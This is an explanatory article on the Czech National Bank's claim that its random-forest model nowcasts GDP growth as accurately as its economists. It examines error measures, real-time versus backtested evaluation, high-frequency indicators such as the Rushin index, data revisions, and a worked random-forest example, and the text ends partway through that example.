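# The Czech National Bank's claim that AI forecasts GDP as well as economists

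## What the governor said and what a GDP nowcast is

On 13 November 2026 Aleš Michl, governor of the Czech National Bank (CNB), gave a lecture at Kyoto University, which the bank lists under the title *AI forecasts GDP as well as economists*. The CNB, the Czech central bank, sets the country's interest rates with the aim of keeping inflation near 2%. GDP, or gross domestic product, is the total output of an economy, and GDP growth is the percentage change in that output after adjusting for price changes. Michl claimed that a machine-learning model at the bank now estimates growth in the current quarter about as accurately as the bank's economists do. On average the model missed the official figure by 0.22 percentage points and the economists by 0.21, according to EconoTimes' *Czech central bank AI matches economists in GDP forecasts* (2026).

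The "AI" in the title is a random forest, a statistical method that builds many decision trees and averages their predictions, as Central Banking's *AI forecasting outperforms traditional methods* explains. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the data (did industrial output rise by more than 1%?) that ends in a number, and the CNB's forest combines 1,000 of these trees. The bank also works with language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, but for other tasks. In February 2025 the CNB's *First use of AI in inflation forecasting at the CNB* described a plan to use two of them, OpenAI's o1 and Grok 2, for medium-term inflation forecasts. AI also helps the bank's staff write machine-learning code and retrain their models. The estimates behind the 0.22 figure came from a single random forest, with no human intervention.

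Michl said the comparison has run in practice since 2023, with the same data and deadline for both sides. The economists could use all the bank's models and their own judgement. He concluded that the machine alone was already as good as they were and predicted that it would soon be better, though for now, in his words, "the judge remains human". A record of estimates supports the claim of rough equality, but there is much less support for the prediction. The machine's average is still a hundredth of a point worse than the economists', and an average over the whole period cannot show whether the model has been catching up.

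Michl has been governor since July 2022, when inflation was 17.5%, and he has made AI a regular theme of his speeches abroad. The Czech National Bank's *Governor's speeches and interviews* lists a talk at the University of Chicago in February 2026 called "Buying Bitcoin, Building AI, Beating Inflation" and another at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in April on "AI-Based Forecasting". On the day of the Kyoto lecture, the bank also published an updated blog post on the accuracy of its models, by Jan Botka, Ondřej Michálek, Michl and Matěj Šarboch. The bank was therefore assessing its own models, and the governor who announced the result also helped write it up. That is normal for a central bank and no reason to disbelieve the numbers, but it makes the details of the comparison more important.

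On 19 November the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), a Basel institution owned by central banks, republished the lecture in its series of central bankers' speeches. It had also posted Michl's *Forever hawkish* (2026), the MIT lecture of 30 April, on 5 May. Speeches in the series carry the speaker's views, and republication does not mean that the BIS checked the numbers. The BIS copy of *Already here, not yet everywhere*, a speech by Joachim Nagel, the president of Germany's central bank, ends with a notice that the views in it "do not necessarily reflect those of the BIS". EconoTimes nonetheless reported that the BIS "said" the Czech model was nearly as accurate as the economists, which makes a governor's account of his own bank look like the finding of an international body.

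### Why a central bank has to estimate the present

Statisticians compile GDP each quarter from surveys and records that take weeks to come in. The Czech Statistical Office publishes a preliminary estimate about a month after a quarter ends and a refined one about a month later. The refined estimate for the first quarter of 2026 appeared on 29 May, almost five months after the quarter began. Kurzy.cz's *GDP Resources and Uses* (2026) reproduces the release, which put growth at 0.2% on the previous quarter and 2.2% on the same quarter a year earlier.

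Other countries have similar delays. According to *Guiding through uncertainty*, a study of Croatian GDP, the European Union's statistics office needs four weeks to produce its first estimate of growth in the EU and the euro area, and Croatia's office needed eight weeks for its first estimate of Croatian growth. Statisticians then revise their estimates as they get better data.

Central banks have to set interest rates before the official GDP figure is out. In mid-March 2026, the latest official Czech growth rate covered October to December 2025. Anyone who wanted to know whether the economy was growing in March had to estimate it from data already available, such as industrial output or electricity use. Economists call this a nowcast, an estimate of growth for a quarter that is under way or just over, made before the official figure is published. The term comes from meteorology. The CNB,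 writing about inflation, defines nowcasting as estimating "current, as yet unpublished" figures.

A nowcast is also the starting point for the bank's forecasts for later years. *Nowcasting Czech GDP in Real Time*, a CNB working paper, explains that policymakers feed their estimates of the present into the core models that produce longer-term forecasts. For example, the Czech National Bank's autumn forecast, *CNB forecast* (2026), came out on 5 November and rests, with some exceptions, on data available by 23 October. By then the third quarter had been over for 23 days, too short a time for the statistical office's preliminary estimate, and the fourth had barely started. The economists needed estimates for both quarters to forecast growth for 2026 as a whole.

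That document also shows how a forecast differs from a nowcast. It puts annual GDP growth at 1.7% in 2026 and 2.5% in each of the next two years. Most of that period has not happened yet, so no indicator can measure it. Such forecasts can change a lot. The Czech National Bank's *The economy continues to grow robustly*, a comment on the results for the last quarter of 2025, put expected growth for 2026 at close to 3%. By November the bank had cut that by more than a percentage point, about six times the average error in Michl's comparison. A revision to a full year's growth is not the same measure as an error for one quarter, but the contrast gives an idea of how much harder it is to forecast future growth than to estimate current growth.

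The lecture's title therefore claims more than its evidence supports. It says that AI "forecasts" GDP, but the two figures, 0.22 and 0.21, concern estimates of the current quarter. They don't show whether a random forest could match the bank's economists on growth in 2027. The blog post of the same day uses the more exact term "nowcasting" in its title.

### What an average error of 0.2 points means

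To find an average error, take the gap between each estimate and the official figure, ignore whether the estimate was too high or too low, and average the gaps. Statisticians call this the mean absolute error. For n quarters, with estimates e and official figures g, it is

average error = (|e₁ − g₁| + |e₂ − g₂| + … + |eₙ − gₙ|) / n

Here is an invented example with three quarters and two estimators. All the figures are growth on the previous quarter, in per cent.

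| Quarter | Official figure | Estimate A | Gap A | Estimate B | Gap B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| Average error | | | 0.2 | | 0.2 |

Ignoring their signs, A's misses add up to 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.6, which averages 0.2 percentage points over the three forecasts. A was too low by 0.1, too high by 0.2 and too low by 0.3, so with the signs included, the misses would partly cancel and average less than 0.1.

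B has the same average error as A, but with two perfect quarters and one bad one. A central bank might well prefer A, because a single large mistake about the state of the economy can do more harm than several small ones. Researchers who want large misses to count for more use the root mean squared error (RMSE), which is the square root of the average squared miss. By this measure, A scores about 0.22 and B about 0.35. The RMSE is never smaller than the average error, and the two are equal only when every miss is the same size. Comparing the CNB's average error of 0.22 with an RMSE from another country therefore can't show that the Czech model is better. Two forecasts can also have the same average error but miss in different quarters, and Michl's two numbers can't rule that out.

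An average error of 0.2 percentage points is about a third of Czech growth in a typical quarter. Output grew by 0.6% on the previous quarter and by 2.6% on the year at the end of 2025, as UniCredit Bank's *Terapie ropného šoku* (2026) reported, and then by 0.2% and 2.2% in the first quarter of 2026. Annual rates of 2.2% to 2.6% work out at roughly 0.55% to 0.65% a quarter. In a weak quarter like the first of 2026, the average error is as large as the growth itself, so an estimate could easily have shown no growth or 0.4% instead of the official 0.2%.

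EconoTimes writes of "quarterly" GDP and does not specify whether the errors concern growth on the previous quarter or on the same quarter a year earlier. This matters less than one might think for the size of the misses. Both rates have the current quarter's output on top of the fraction and differ only in the quarter underneath:

1 + growth on the year = (1 + growth on the quarter) × (output last quarter / output a year ago)

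The last bracket is already known when the estimate is made, apart from later revisions. For the first quarter of 2026 it was about 1.02, so a miss of 0.21 points in quarterly growth becomes a miss of about 0.214 points in annual growth, which is practically the same. The miss looks smaller in annual terms because 0.2 points is about a tenth of annual growth of 2.2%, but as large as quarterly growth of 0.2%.

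A low average error in a calm period may also reflect the calm as much as the estimator's skill, so it needs to be compared with the error of a simple benchmark. For example, someone with no data who guessed growth of 0.4% on the previous quarter for both the end of 2025 and the start of 2026 would have had an average error of 0.2 percentage points, since the official figures were 0.6% and 0.2%. These two quarters prove nothing about the CNB's model or its economists.

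The average errors of the economists and the machine differ by only 0.01 percentage points, while the statistical office publishes growth to the nearest 0.1 points. A 0.1-point revision to the official figure for a single quarter would change each side's error in that quarter by up to ten times the gap between their averages. These numbers therefore don't show that either side forecast better.

### Live tests and backtests

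The Czech comparison is probably most valuable for its timing. Michl says the bank has run the model alongside its economists in its regular work since 2023, which makes this a live test, with both estimates made before anyone knows the official figure. Most evidence on nowcasting comes from backtests, in which researchers check how a current model would have done on past quarters.

A backtest can make a model look more accurate than it is in several ways. The researcher may use today's data, which include revisions that nobody had at the time. Data vintages, which are the figures as they stood on a given day in the past, avoid this problem. The researcher may also fit the model to the same quarters it then has to estimate. Careful researchers hold those quarters back and call the test "out-of-sample", as Kocenda and Poghosyan (2020) did in a retrospective comparison of models for 18 EU countries.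 The hardest problem to fix is that someone who tries forty versions of a model, knowing how every quarter turned out, will tend to keep the version that suits those quarters, even without meaning to cheat.

The 2016 study *Nowcasting Czech GDP in real time* tested a dynamic factor model, which summarises many indicators by a few common movements and estimates GDP from those. The test covered 2005 to 2012 and used the data as they stood at the time, before later revisions and without indicators that had not yet been published. The model was about as accurate as the CNB's own nowcasts. A model that roughly equals the bank's economists is therefore not new, and this one was not even machine learning in Michl's sense. Combining the model's nowcasts with the bank's gave more accurate results than either alone, which suggests that the two were making partly different mistakes. The averages from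 Kyoto do not show whether the same is true of the random forest.

Michl's comparison has the advantage that nobody could pick the winner after the event, provided that the bank kept its original estimates and did not rerun old quarters with a newer model. But a live test is slow, because it yields only four results a year, whereas the backtest on 2005 to 2012 could cover eight years at once. If the machine does become better than the economists, as Michl expects, but only by a few hundredths of a point, the bank will need many years of quarterly figures to tell that improvement from luck.

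## The data that arrive before the GDP figure

Neither the economists nor the random forest could use data that statisticians had not yet published. In its report on the Kyoto lecture, EconoTimes mentions dozens of indicators, including weekly electricity consumption and truck traffic. These indicators are data series that come out before GDP and tend to move with it. Factories use electricity and send their goods by truck, so both series react within days when production drops.

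There are more monthly series. Adam, Michálek and colleagues (2021) searched through 231 of them for *The Rushin Index*, a CNB working paper that Michl co-wrote before he became governor. The series included industrial and construction output, retail and service sales, surveys of business and consumer confidence, car registrations, foreign trade and motorway tolls. Many were German, such as new orders for machinery and motor vehicles, because Germany is the Czech Republic's most important trading partner.

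The slower series generally follow GDP more closely, because GDP is largely the sum of what industries and services produce. On a scale where 1 means that two series move in perfect step and 0 means no link, the correlation with quarter-on-quarter GDP growth was 0.90 for sales in market services, 0.82 for manufacturing output, 0.77 for electricity consumption and 0.53 for the Prague stock index. But industrial output and retail sales usually come out about six weeks after the end of the month. *Short-Term Forecasting of Slovak GDP Based on High-Frequency Data* (Lörinc, 2025) lists publication dates for neighbouring Slovakia, and this section uses those dates for the faster series.

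| Series | Frequency | Usual publication | Country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity consumption | Daily | Next day | Slovakia |
| Truck tolls | Weekly | Monday of the next week | Slovakia |
| Consumer and business confidence | Monthly | 23rd to 27th of the same month | Slovakia |
| Business climate survey by the ifo institute | Monthly | Before the month ends | Germany |
| New car registrations | Monthly | 20th of the next month | Slovakia |
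| Retail sales | Monthly | About six weeks after the month | Czech Republic |
| Industrial output | Monthly | About six weeks after the month | Czech Republic |
| GDP, preliminary estimate | Quarterly | About a month after the quarter | Czech Republic |

### One quarter from start to finish

In the first week of April 2026, someone estimating Czech GDP growth for the second quarter (1 April to 30 June) would have had a few days of electricity data and almost nothing else about that quarter. With the usual delays, the newest industrial output figure would have been for January, and the newest official GDP growth rate would have been for the last quarter of 2025.

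By the end of April they also had that month's confidence surveys, four weeks of electricity and truck data, and the preliminary GDP estimate for the first quarter. March's industrial output followed in mid-May, but it covered the previous quarter. The first output and retail sales figures for April didn't arrive until about the middle of June, two weeks before the quarter ended.

On 30 June the electricity and truck data were almost complete and the surveys for all three months were out, but industrial output covered only April. May's figure came in mid-July. The Czech National Bank's economists stopped adding data to their summer forecast on 24 July, with some exceptions. A week later, the first official estimate showed growth of 0.4% on the previous quarter and 2% on the same quarter a year earlier, as Hradil (2026) reported in *Českému průmyslovému sektoru se daří až podezřele dobře*.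 June's industrial output was not due until mid-August, so one of the three months of industrial data was still missing the day before the GDP release.

The date of a nowcast therefore matters a great deal. Adam and colleagues tested how well their weekly index of economic activity, the Rushin, explained past quarter-on-quarter GDP growth. Its value at the end of the quarter's first month explained less than 40% of the variation. Adding the value at the end of the second month raised that to 83%, and the third month added almost nothing. An average error of 0.22 percentage points would be much harder to achieve at the end of April than in late July.

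### Combining weekly, monthly and quarterly series

Each quarter has about 13 weekly electricity figures, three monthly industrial output figures and one GDP figure. Most statistical methods need a table in which every series has a value in every row, so the forecaster has to fit these different frequencies into one table.

The simplest way to combine the faster series with quarterly GDP is to average them over the quarter, but this hides when in the quarter a change happened. If electricity consumption falls by 20% in the last two weeks, the quarterly average falls by only about 3%, although the next quarter starts 20% lower. Another way is to treat every series as weekly. Adam and colleagues put each monthly figure in the last week of its month and left the other weeks empty, to be filled in later. Lörinc did much the same, with GDP in the last week of each quarter. A third method, mixed-data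 sampling, keeps GDP quarterly but gives each monthly or weekly figure its own weight in the equation.

*Forecasting Czech GDP Using Mixed Frequency Data Models* tested mixed-data sampling and two other kinds of model on the years 2005 to 2014. The CNB's own forecasts were more accurate at short horizons, while some of the models did as well or slightly better at longer ones. Careful handling of frequencies was therefore not enough to beat the bank's economists at short-horizon estimates, the kind Michl's comparison is about.

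The other problem is that the series end on different dates, which economists call a "ragged edge". On 30 June 2026, the electricity data ran to the end of June, but the industrial output data stopped in April. Dropping everything after April would discard two months of electricity data, so forecasters usually estimate the missing figures. They can extend each series from its own past pattern, as Adam and colleagues did when they tested their index against monthly indicators.

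Extrapolating the missing months can go badly wrong at a turning point. The Rushin fell steeply in October 2020 with the second wave of the pandemic. The method extended the fall over the next two months and produced a negative value for the quarter, although the last observed value was still 4.4%. The resulting nowcast was far from the official figure.

Many models instead use a Kalman filter, an algorithm that keeps a running estimate of something that can't be measured directly, such as the pace of economic activity, and corrects the estimate whenever a new figure arrives. If a figure is missing, the algorithm carries the estimate forward uncorrected. In Lörinc's dynamic factor model, all the series depend partly on one common movement, so a drop in truck traffic can lower the estimate of industrial output for a month that statisticians haven't yet reported.

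### The Rushin index

Michl's interest in fast data goes back to the start of the pandemic. In April 2020 Michl, then a member of the CNB's Bank Board, and Tomáš Adam, an economist at the bank, used electricity consumption to make a first assessment of the lockdown's effect on the Czech economy. The bank presented the weekly index in March 2021 and published the working paper, *The Rushin*, that September. The paper explains the index's name as an allusion to Alois Rašín, a politician from the early years of Czechoslovakia, and to the rush to get timely data. Ondřej Michálek, another of the paper's four authors, also co-wrote the 2026 blog post on the accuracy of the bank's nowcasts.

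The index combines four weekly and six monthly series. The weekly ones are electricity consumption, the distance driven by trucks on German toll roads, the Prague stock index and Google searches for the Czech word for unemployment benefits. The monthly ones are sales in market services, manufacturing output, retail sales, the ifo survey, a leading indicator from the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) and truck tolls on two Czech motorways. The index leaves out air pollution and the amount of cash in circulation, which were also tried.

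The electricity data needed the most preparation, because consumption depends on the hour, the day and the weather as well as the economy. Adam and colleagues kept only the data from 8 am to 6 pm on working days and estimated the effect of temperature. At around freezing point, a drop of one degree adds about 119 megawatts to a typical load of 10,700, or 1.1%. GDP grew by only 0.4% in the second quarter of 2026, so a cold spell could easily be mistaken for an economic boom. They then removed the effects of temperature, public holidays and Christmas week, and filtered out the remaining seasonal patterns.

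They then turned each weekly series into a growth rate:

growth = (average of the last 13 weeks / average of the 13 weeks before − 1) × 100

For the monthly series they compared three months with the previous three. At the end of a quarter, both calculations give growth on the previous quarter. After filling the gaps with a Kalman filter, the authors combined the ten series by principal component analysis, a method that finds the weighted average that best captures their common movement. Finally, they rescaled the result to have the same average and the same typical swings as quarterly GDP growth:

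Rushin = (weighted average / its standard deviation) × standard deviation of GDP growth + average GDP growth

The paper stresses that the index fits GDP well although GDP growth does not enter it directly. Apart from the rescaling, this is true of the formula, but GDP also guided the choice of series. The authors tested how strongly each candidate had moved with GDP growth, including versions shifted by weeks or months. Of 916 monthly versions, 514 passed, and the authors then narrowed the list further, partly by judgement. Some of the good fit from 2008 to 2021 must come from choosing series that had fitted those years. The Czech National Bank's *The Rushin economic activity index* acknowledges the related limitation that its analysis kept the list of inputs fixed although the economy's structure was changing.

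The bank now updates the Rushin monthly. On 8 June 2026 it estimated quarterly growth at 0.5% for the 13 weeks from 9 March to 7 June, according to the Czech National Bank's *The Rushin*. This was close to the official 0.4% for the second quarter, but the two periods only partly overlap. The bank's analysts use the index as one of their indicators, but the bank does not treat it as an official nowcast.

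### Whether fast data improve the estimate

The Rushin's accuracy depends heavily on the period. Adam and colleagues compared it with 15 simple equations built on monthly indicators, using only the data forecasters would have had at the time. From 2016 to 2019, the index's end-of-quarter estimates of quarter-on-quarter growth had an RMSE (an error measure that gives large misses more weight) of 0.69 percentage points. The other equations had RMSEs between 0.65 and 0.98. Adam and colleagues concluded that the index was about as good as the alternatives in normal times.

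From January 2020 to March 2021 all the errors were much larger, but the Rushin's final estimates were the most accurate, with an RMSE of 1.6 points against 1.8 to 5.1 for the others. In April 2020 it already pointed to a sharp downturn, while most of the monthly equations still implied growth or a slight decline. These results cover only five quarters of an exceptional crisis, when governments closed whole industries and the effects took weeks to appear in the monthly statistics.

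Lörinc found nearly the opposite in Slovakia. He estimated year-on-year GDP growth for 17 quarters, from the start of 2020 to early 2024. A model with 17 monthly and quarterly series had an RMSE of 3.30 percentage points. When he added ten weekly series, including electricity, tolls, flights and petrol prices, the error rose to 4.20, slightly worse than the 4.12 of a naive model that used only past GDP growth. The model with weekly data did fairly well in calm periods but missed the collapse of 2020 and the recovery of 2021, when fast data should have been most useful.

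Lörinc suggests that some of the weekly series were too volatile and that he may not have adjusted them properly for seasons and holidays. Adding many poorly prepared series can obscure the movement they have in common. Electricity consumption supports this explanation, since its correlation with GDP was −0.18 in his study and 0.77 in the Czech paper. He compared consumption with the same week a year earlier, which removes ordinary seasonal variation but not the effect of an unusually warm winter, while Adam and colleagues corrected for temperature directly. The two papers also use different years and different growth rates, so the weather may not explain the whole difference. Some of the Slovak series were also very new. Cash-register sales data began in February 2020, weeks before the first lockdown.

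In a further version, Lörinc averaged the weekly series over each month and dropped five that had only a weak link to GDP, including electricity. The RMSE fell to 3.03, lower than without any weekly data. This is weaker evidence for using fast data more carefully than it appears, because he made the changes after seeing the first model fail, and he admits that the cut-off for dropping series was somewhat arbitrary. The cash-register series passed the cut-off because of a correlation that he could only have calculated from the pandemic onwards, almost exactly the period of the test, so a forecaster in 2020 could not have made the same choice.

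Even well-prepared series can become less useful over time. The European Central Bank (ECB) warns that strikes and unusual weather can distort the data, and that changes in the economy can alter how a series behaves. For example, if more factories generate their own solar power, they take less electricity from the grid without producing any less.

The Czech and Slovak results suggest that a few carefully cleaned fast series can give an early warning of a sudden shock but add little in normal times. Michl's comparison began in 2023, after the lockdowns, so electricity and truck data may have contributed less to the 0.22 figure than their prominence in the lecture implies.

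### Revisions to GDP

The Czech GDP figures for the fourth quarter of 2025 included a revision to the third quarter. A UniCredit Bank table based on the statistical office's data gives the revised third-quarter growth rate as 2.8% year on year. Anyone estimating fourth-quarter growth in January had to start from an earlier figure for the third quarter.

Such changes can affect a nowcast even when they concern a different quarter. If the office raises its estimate of third-quarter output by 0.1% and leaves its fourth-quarter estimate unchanged, growth between the two quarters falls by about 0.1 percentage points. This is almost half the average error in Michl's comparison, and the forecaster could not have prevented it. Year-on-year growth in the fourth quarter would stay the same, because it isn't calculated from third-quarter output.

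*Forecasting Czech GDP Using Mixed Frequency Data Models* used data vintages, the figures as they stood at the time. Adam and colleagues accounted for publication delays but used the final versions of the figures, so they tested the Rushin on somewhat better data than anyone had at the time. The index also changes as new figures arrive, and its estimate of the slump in the second quarter of 2020 changed substantially. Even in a live test, the official GDP figure can change later, so a nowcast may have a different error against the preliminary estimate than against the refined one.

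## How a random forest estimates GDP growth

Once the indicators are in a table with one row per quarter, a random forest estimates the current quarter's GDP growth by averaging growth in past quarters with similar indicators. The American statistician Leo Breiman introduced the method in 2001. Gawthorpe (2021) first tested it on the Czech economy in *Random Forest as a Model for Czech Forecasting* and found its one-step-ahead forecasts more accurate than those of the finance ministry and the CNB. The method is simple enough to work through by hand, starting with a single tree.

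### Growing one tree by hand

The table below contains eight invented quarters. All the figures are percentage changes on the previous quarter.

| Quarter | Electricity use | Truck traffic | GDP growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.4 | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 3 | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.1 |
| 4 | −1.2 | −3.0 | −0.5 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| 6 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 1.0 |
| 7 | 1.2 | −1.2 | 0.1 |
| 8 | 0.4 | −2.2 | −0.3 |

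Without the two indicators, the best forecast for every quarter is the average, 0.2%. The squared gaps between that average and the eight growth figures add up to 1.88. A regression tree lowers this squared error by splitting the quarters into groups and predicting each group's average.

A split divides the quarters into those where one indicator is below a certain value and the rest. An indicator with eight different values can be cut in seven places, usually halfway between neighbouring values, so two indicators give 14 possible splits. For each split, the algorithm calculates the average growth in both groups and adds up the squared differences between each quarter's growth and its group's average.

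| Quarters in the lower group | Cut in truck traffic | Squared error | Cut in electricity use | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.6 | 1.32 | −1.0 | 1.32 |
| 2 | −1.7 | 0.92 | −0.6 | 1.21 |
| 3 | −1.0 | 0.98 | −0.1 | 1.54 |
| 4 | 0.0 | **0.60** | 0.3 | 1.56 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 1.35 | 0.7 | 0.98 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 1.21 | 1.1 | 1.55 |
| 7 | 2.1 | 1.15 | 1.3 | 1.15 |

The best cut is at zero growth in truck traffic, so the tree first splits the quarters by whether traffic rose. In the four quarters when traffic fell, GDP growth averaged −0.2%, with a squared error of 0.20. In the four when traffic rose, GDP growth averaged 0.6%, with a squared error of 0.40.

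The algorithm then repeats the search inside each group. For the quarters when traffic rose, the best cut is at 0.6% in electricity use, which separates quarters 1 and 5 from quarters 2 and 6. For the quarters when traffic fell, the best cut is again in truck traffic, at −1.7%. If the tree stops there, it has four end groups.

| Truck traffic | Electricity use | Past quarters | Predicted GDP growth |
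|---|---|---|---|
| Fell by more than 1.7% | Any | 4 and 8 | −0.4 |
| Fell by less than 1.7% | Any | 3 and 7 | 0.0 |
| Rose | Rose by less than 0.6%, or fell | 1 and 5 | 0.3 |
| Rose | Rose by more than 0.6% | 2 and 6 | 0.9 |

The squared error has fallen from 1.88 to 0.08. Suppose that in a ninth quarter truck traffic rises by 1.5% and electricity use by 1.1%. That quarter belongs with quarters 2 and 6, so the tree's estimate of growth is 0.9%.

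One more round of splitting would put every quarter in its own group and reduce the squared error to zero. The tree would then reproduce the past perfectly, including the effects of one-off events such as a strike or a warm February. Statisticians call this overfitting, and *Nowcasting GDP using machine learning methods* (Kant, Pick and de Winter, 2024), a study of Dutch GDP, describes it as the usual problem with trees grown without limits. Even small trees are unstable. Each split depends on the ones above it, so a slightly different set of quarters can change the first split and with it the whole tree.

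### From one tree to a forest

A random forest turns this instability to use by growing each of its trees on slightly different data. The full algorithm has five steps:

1. Draw quarters from the table at random, putting each one back before the next draw, until the new sample is as long as the original. Some quarters will appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. Pick a few of the indicators at random and find the best split using only those.
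3. Do the same in each new group, with a fresh random pick of indicators every time, until the groups are small enough.
4. Go back to step 1 and grow another tree, until there are as many as planned.
5. Run the current quarter's indicators through every tree and average the predictions.

Suppose step 1 draws quarters 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7 and 7, leaving out 5 and 8, and step 2 picks only electricity use. The best cut is then at −0.6%. In the upper group, step 2 picks truck traffic, and the best cut is at −0.2%. The ninth quarter falls in a group with quarter 1, quarter 6 and the two copies of quarter 2. The group's average growth is 0.75%, compared with 0.9% from the first tree. A forest of just these two trees would estimate growth of 0.825%.

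With eight quarters, a random draw leaves out about a third of them on average, and the share approaches 37% as the series gets longer. A forecaster can test the forest on the left-out quarters with little extra work by predicting each one using only the trees that did not train on it.

Researchers differ in how often they pick indicators. *AI-Based Forecasting of Czech Inflation* (Blaha, Botka and colleagues, 2026), a CNB working paper that Michl co-wrote, uses a new random pick at each split, as in step 2. Kant and colleagues pick indicators once for each tree. They started from 83 monthly indicators and gave each month of the quarter its own column, which makes 249 columns. For every nowcast, they used an automated search to find how many of those columns, from one to all 249, each tree should use to perform best on quarters they had set aside. They set aside 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the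 quarters in turn and averaged the results. Each forest had 400 trees.

The CNB's GDP forest is larger, with 1,000 trees. EconoTimes's account of the lecture mentions "dozens of indicators" in one place and "hundreds of data series" in another. Both may be right, since the Dutch study turned 83 indicators into 249 series by giving each month of a quarter a separate column.

### Why averaging helps

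Imagine that history had turned out slightly differently and produced other data from the same economy. A tree grown on those data would give a somewhat different estimate for the current quarter. Let σ² be the variance of one tree's estimate across such alternative histories and random draws, ρ the correlation between the estimates of any two trees, and B the number of trees. The variance of their average has B terms for the individual trees and B(B − 1) terms for the pairs:

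variance of the average = (1/B²) × [Bσ² + B(B − 1)ρσ²] = ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/B

The second term shrinks as the forest grows and is almost zero with 1,000 trees. The first term does not depend on B. It comes from what the trees have in common, which is a lot because they all grow from the same few quarters of data.

Take σ = 0.5 percentage points and ρ = 0.3. The first term is then 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.075, and the standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, falls as follows:

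| Number of trees | Standard deviation (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 |
| 10 | 0.304 |
| 100 | 0.277 |
| 400 | 0.275 |
| 1,000 | 0.274 |
| No limit | 0.274 |

The CNB's use of 1,000 trees has little to do with how accurate its model is. Ten trees already provide most of the benefit, and going from the 400 in the Dutch study to 1,000 would change the result by less than a thousandth of a point.

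Making the trees less alike helps much more. If ρ fell from 0.3 to 0.2, the standard deviation with 1,000 trees would drop from 0.27 to 0.22. This is why the algorithm restricts the choice of indicators at each split. If truck traffic were the best single indicator and every tree could use it, nearly every tree would split on it first, and averaging them would achieve little. But a tree that has to do without its best indicator gives a worse estimate. In this example, the forest would still improve if σ rose from 0.5 to 0.55, since its standard deviation would be about 0.25. If σ rose above roughly 0.61, the forest would be worse than before.

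The formula only covers the part of the error that varies with the data and the random draws. If none of the indicators captures a jump in government spending, all the trees will err in the same direction, and averaging them won't remove that error. The similarity between the 0.27 above and the CNB's average error of 0.22 is therefore a coincidence.

Michl also said in Kyoto that the combined result outperformed any of the component models. Averaging guarantees only that the forest's squared error will not exceed the average squared error of its trees, so a particular tree can still beat the forest. In the example with two trees, the estimates were 0.9% and 0.75%, with an average of 0.825%. The average is closer than either tree if the official figure turns out to be 0.8%, but the second tree is closer if it is 0.7%. Nobody knows in advance which tree will be closest, so the average is the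 sensible choice.

### Many indicators and few quarters

Czech quarterly GDP figures go back to the mid-1990s, which gives about 120 quarters. Kant and colleagues had 108 quarters of Dutch data, from 1992 to 2018, and more than twice as many columns. An ordinary regression gives every column a weight and chooses the weights that best fit past growth. With more weights than quarters, infinitely many sets of weights fit past growth perfectly, so the regression can't determine which set to use.

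A tree avoids the problem by using one column at a time. Columns that never produce a good split are not used. Each split is also chosen to predict GDP growth, whereas a dynamic factor model first summarises how the indicators move together, whether or not that movement is closely related to GDP.

Trees also handle thresholds automatically. If a 1% fall in truck traffic means little but a 3% fall means a recession, a straight line through the data would exaggerate the first and understate the second. An indicator may also matter only in combination with another. In the tree above, electricity use makes no difference to the estimate when truck traffic falls, but when traffic rises, the estimate is 0.3% or 0.9% depending on electricity use. Nobody had to specify that relationship in advance, whereas an economist using a regression would have to think of it and add a term for it.

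This flexibility is a disadvantage when the true relationship is simple. If GDP growth rises steadily with truck traffic, a regression needs only two numbers to describe the line. A tree can only approximate the line with a series of flat steps, and it needs several quarters of data for each step. With only 120 quarters, the tree will have either a few coarse steps or many unreliable ones.

Forests show the same mix of strengths and weaknesses in forecasting inflation, where economists have tried them more often. Blaha and colleagues review studies in which forests did especially well when there were many indicators, relationships were not linear or the economy changed abruptly. In a study of British inflation, a form of linear regression gave more stable forecasts than forests, and the researchers suggested that a forest's flexibility can add noise when inflation is fairly steady. A Dutch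 study found that linear methods did better than trees when there were few indicators to choose from.

These findings concern prices rather than output, but they also bear on the Czech comparison. The CNB has tested its forest only since 2023, in years without a collapse or a boom, when a linear model may forecast almost as well. The forest's performance in that period is therefore weak evidence that thresholds and interactions improve its forecasts. To test whether they do, the bank would need to compare the forest with a linear model using the same indicators on the same dates.

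### Collapses outside the training data

A forest's estimate is always a weighted average of past growth figures. For the ninth quarter in the example, the first tree gives half the weight to quarter 2 and half to quarter 6. The second gives a quarter of the weight to quarter 1, half to quarter 2 and a quarter to quarter 6. In general, with past growth rates g and weights w, the forest's estimate is

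estimate = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + wₙgₙ

where the weight of a past quarter depends on how often it shares an end group with the current one. Blaha and colleagues use the same weights to estimate a whole range of possible inflation rates. No weight is negative and they add up to 1, so the estimate can never be lower than the worst quarter in the data or higher than the best.

In spring 2020, Czech output fell by more than 8% on the previous quarter, far more than in any quarter of the 2008–2009 financial crisis. A standard forest trained on the years before the pandemic could not have estimated a fall that large, whatever the indicators showed. If truck traffic in the invented example fell by 30%, the first tree's estimate would be −0.4%, the same as for a fall of 2%.

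Forests tend to understate ordinary recessions and booms as well as extreme ones. Quarter 4 had the lowest growth of the eight quarters, at −0.5%, but a forest could only estimate that figure if quarter 4 were alone in the relevant end group of every tree. Normally it shares a group with milder quarters, which pull the estimate towards the middle.

Adding the pandemic to the training data widens the range of growth rates the forest can estimate, but it can also distort the averages in the end groups. Suppose an end group contains four quarters with growth of −0.3% and one with −8%. Its average is about −1.8%, which isn't close to any of them. The next time the indicators weaken a little, trees with such a group will give far too low an estimate. A forecaster can leave the pandemic out, but then the forest is no better able to predict another collapse than it was in 2019.

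One remedy is to put linear models inside the trees. Instead of predicting the average of an end group, the tree fits a line to the quarters in it. The group with the steepest falls in truck traffic contains quarter 4 (traffic −3.0%, growth −0.5%) and quarter 8 (traffic −2.2%, growth −0.3%). The line through those two points is

growth = 0.25 + 0.25 × change in truck traffic

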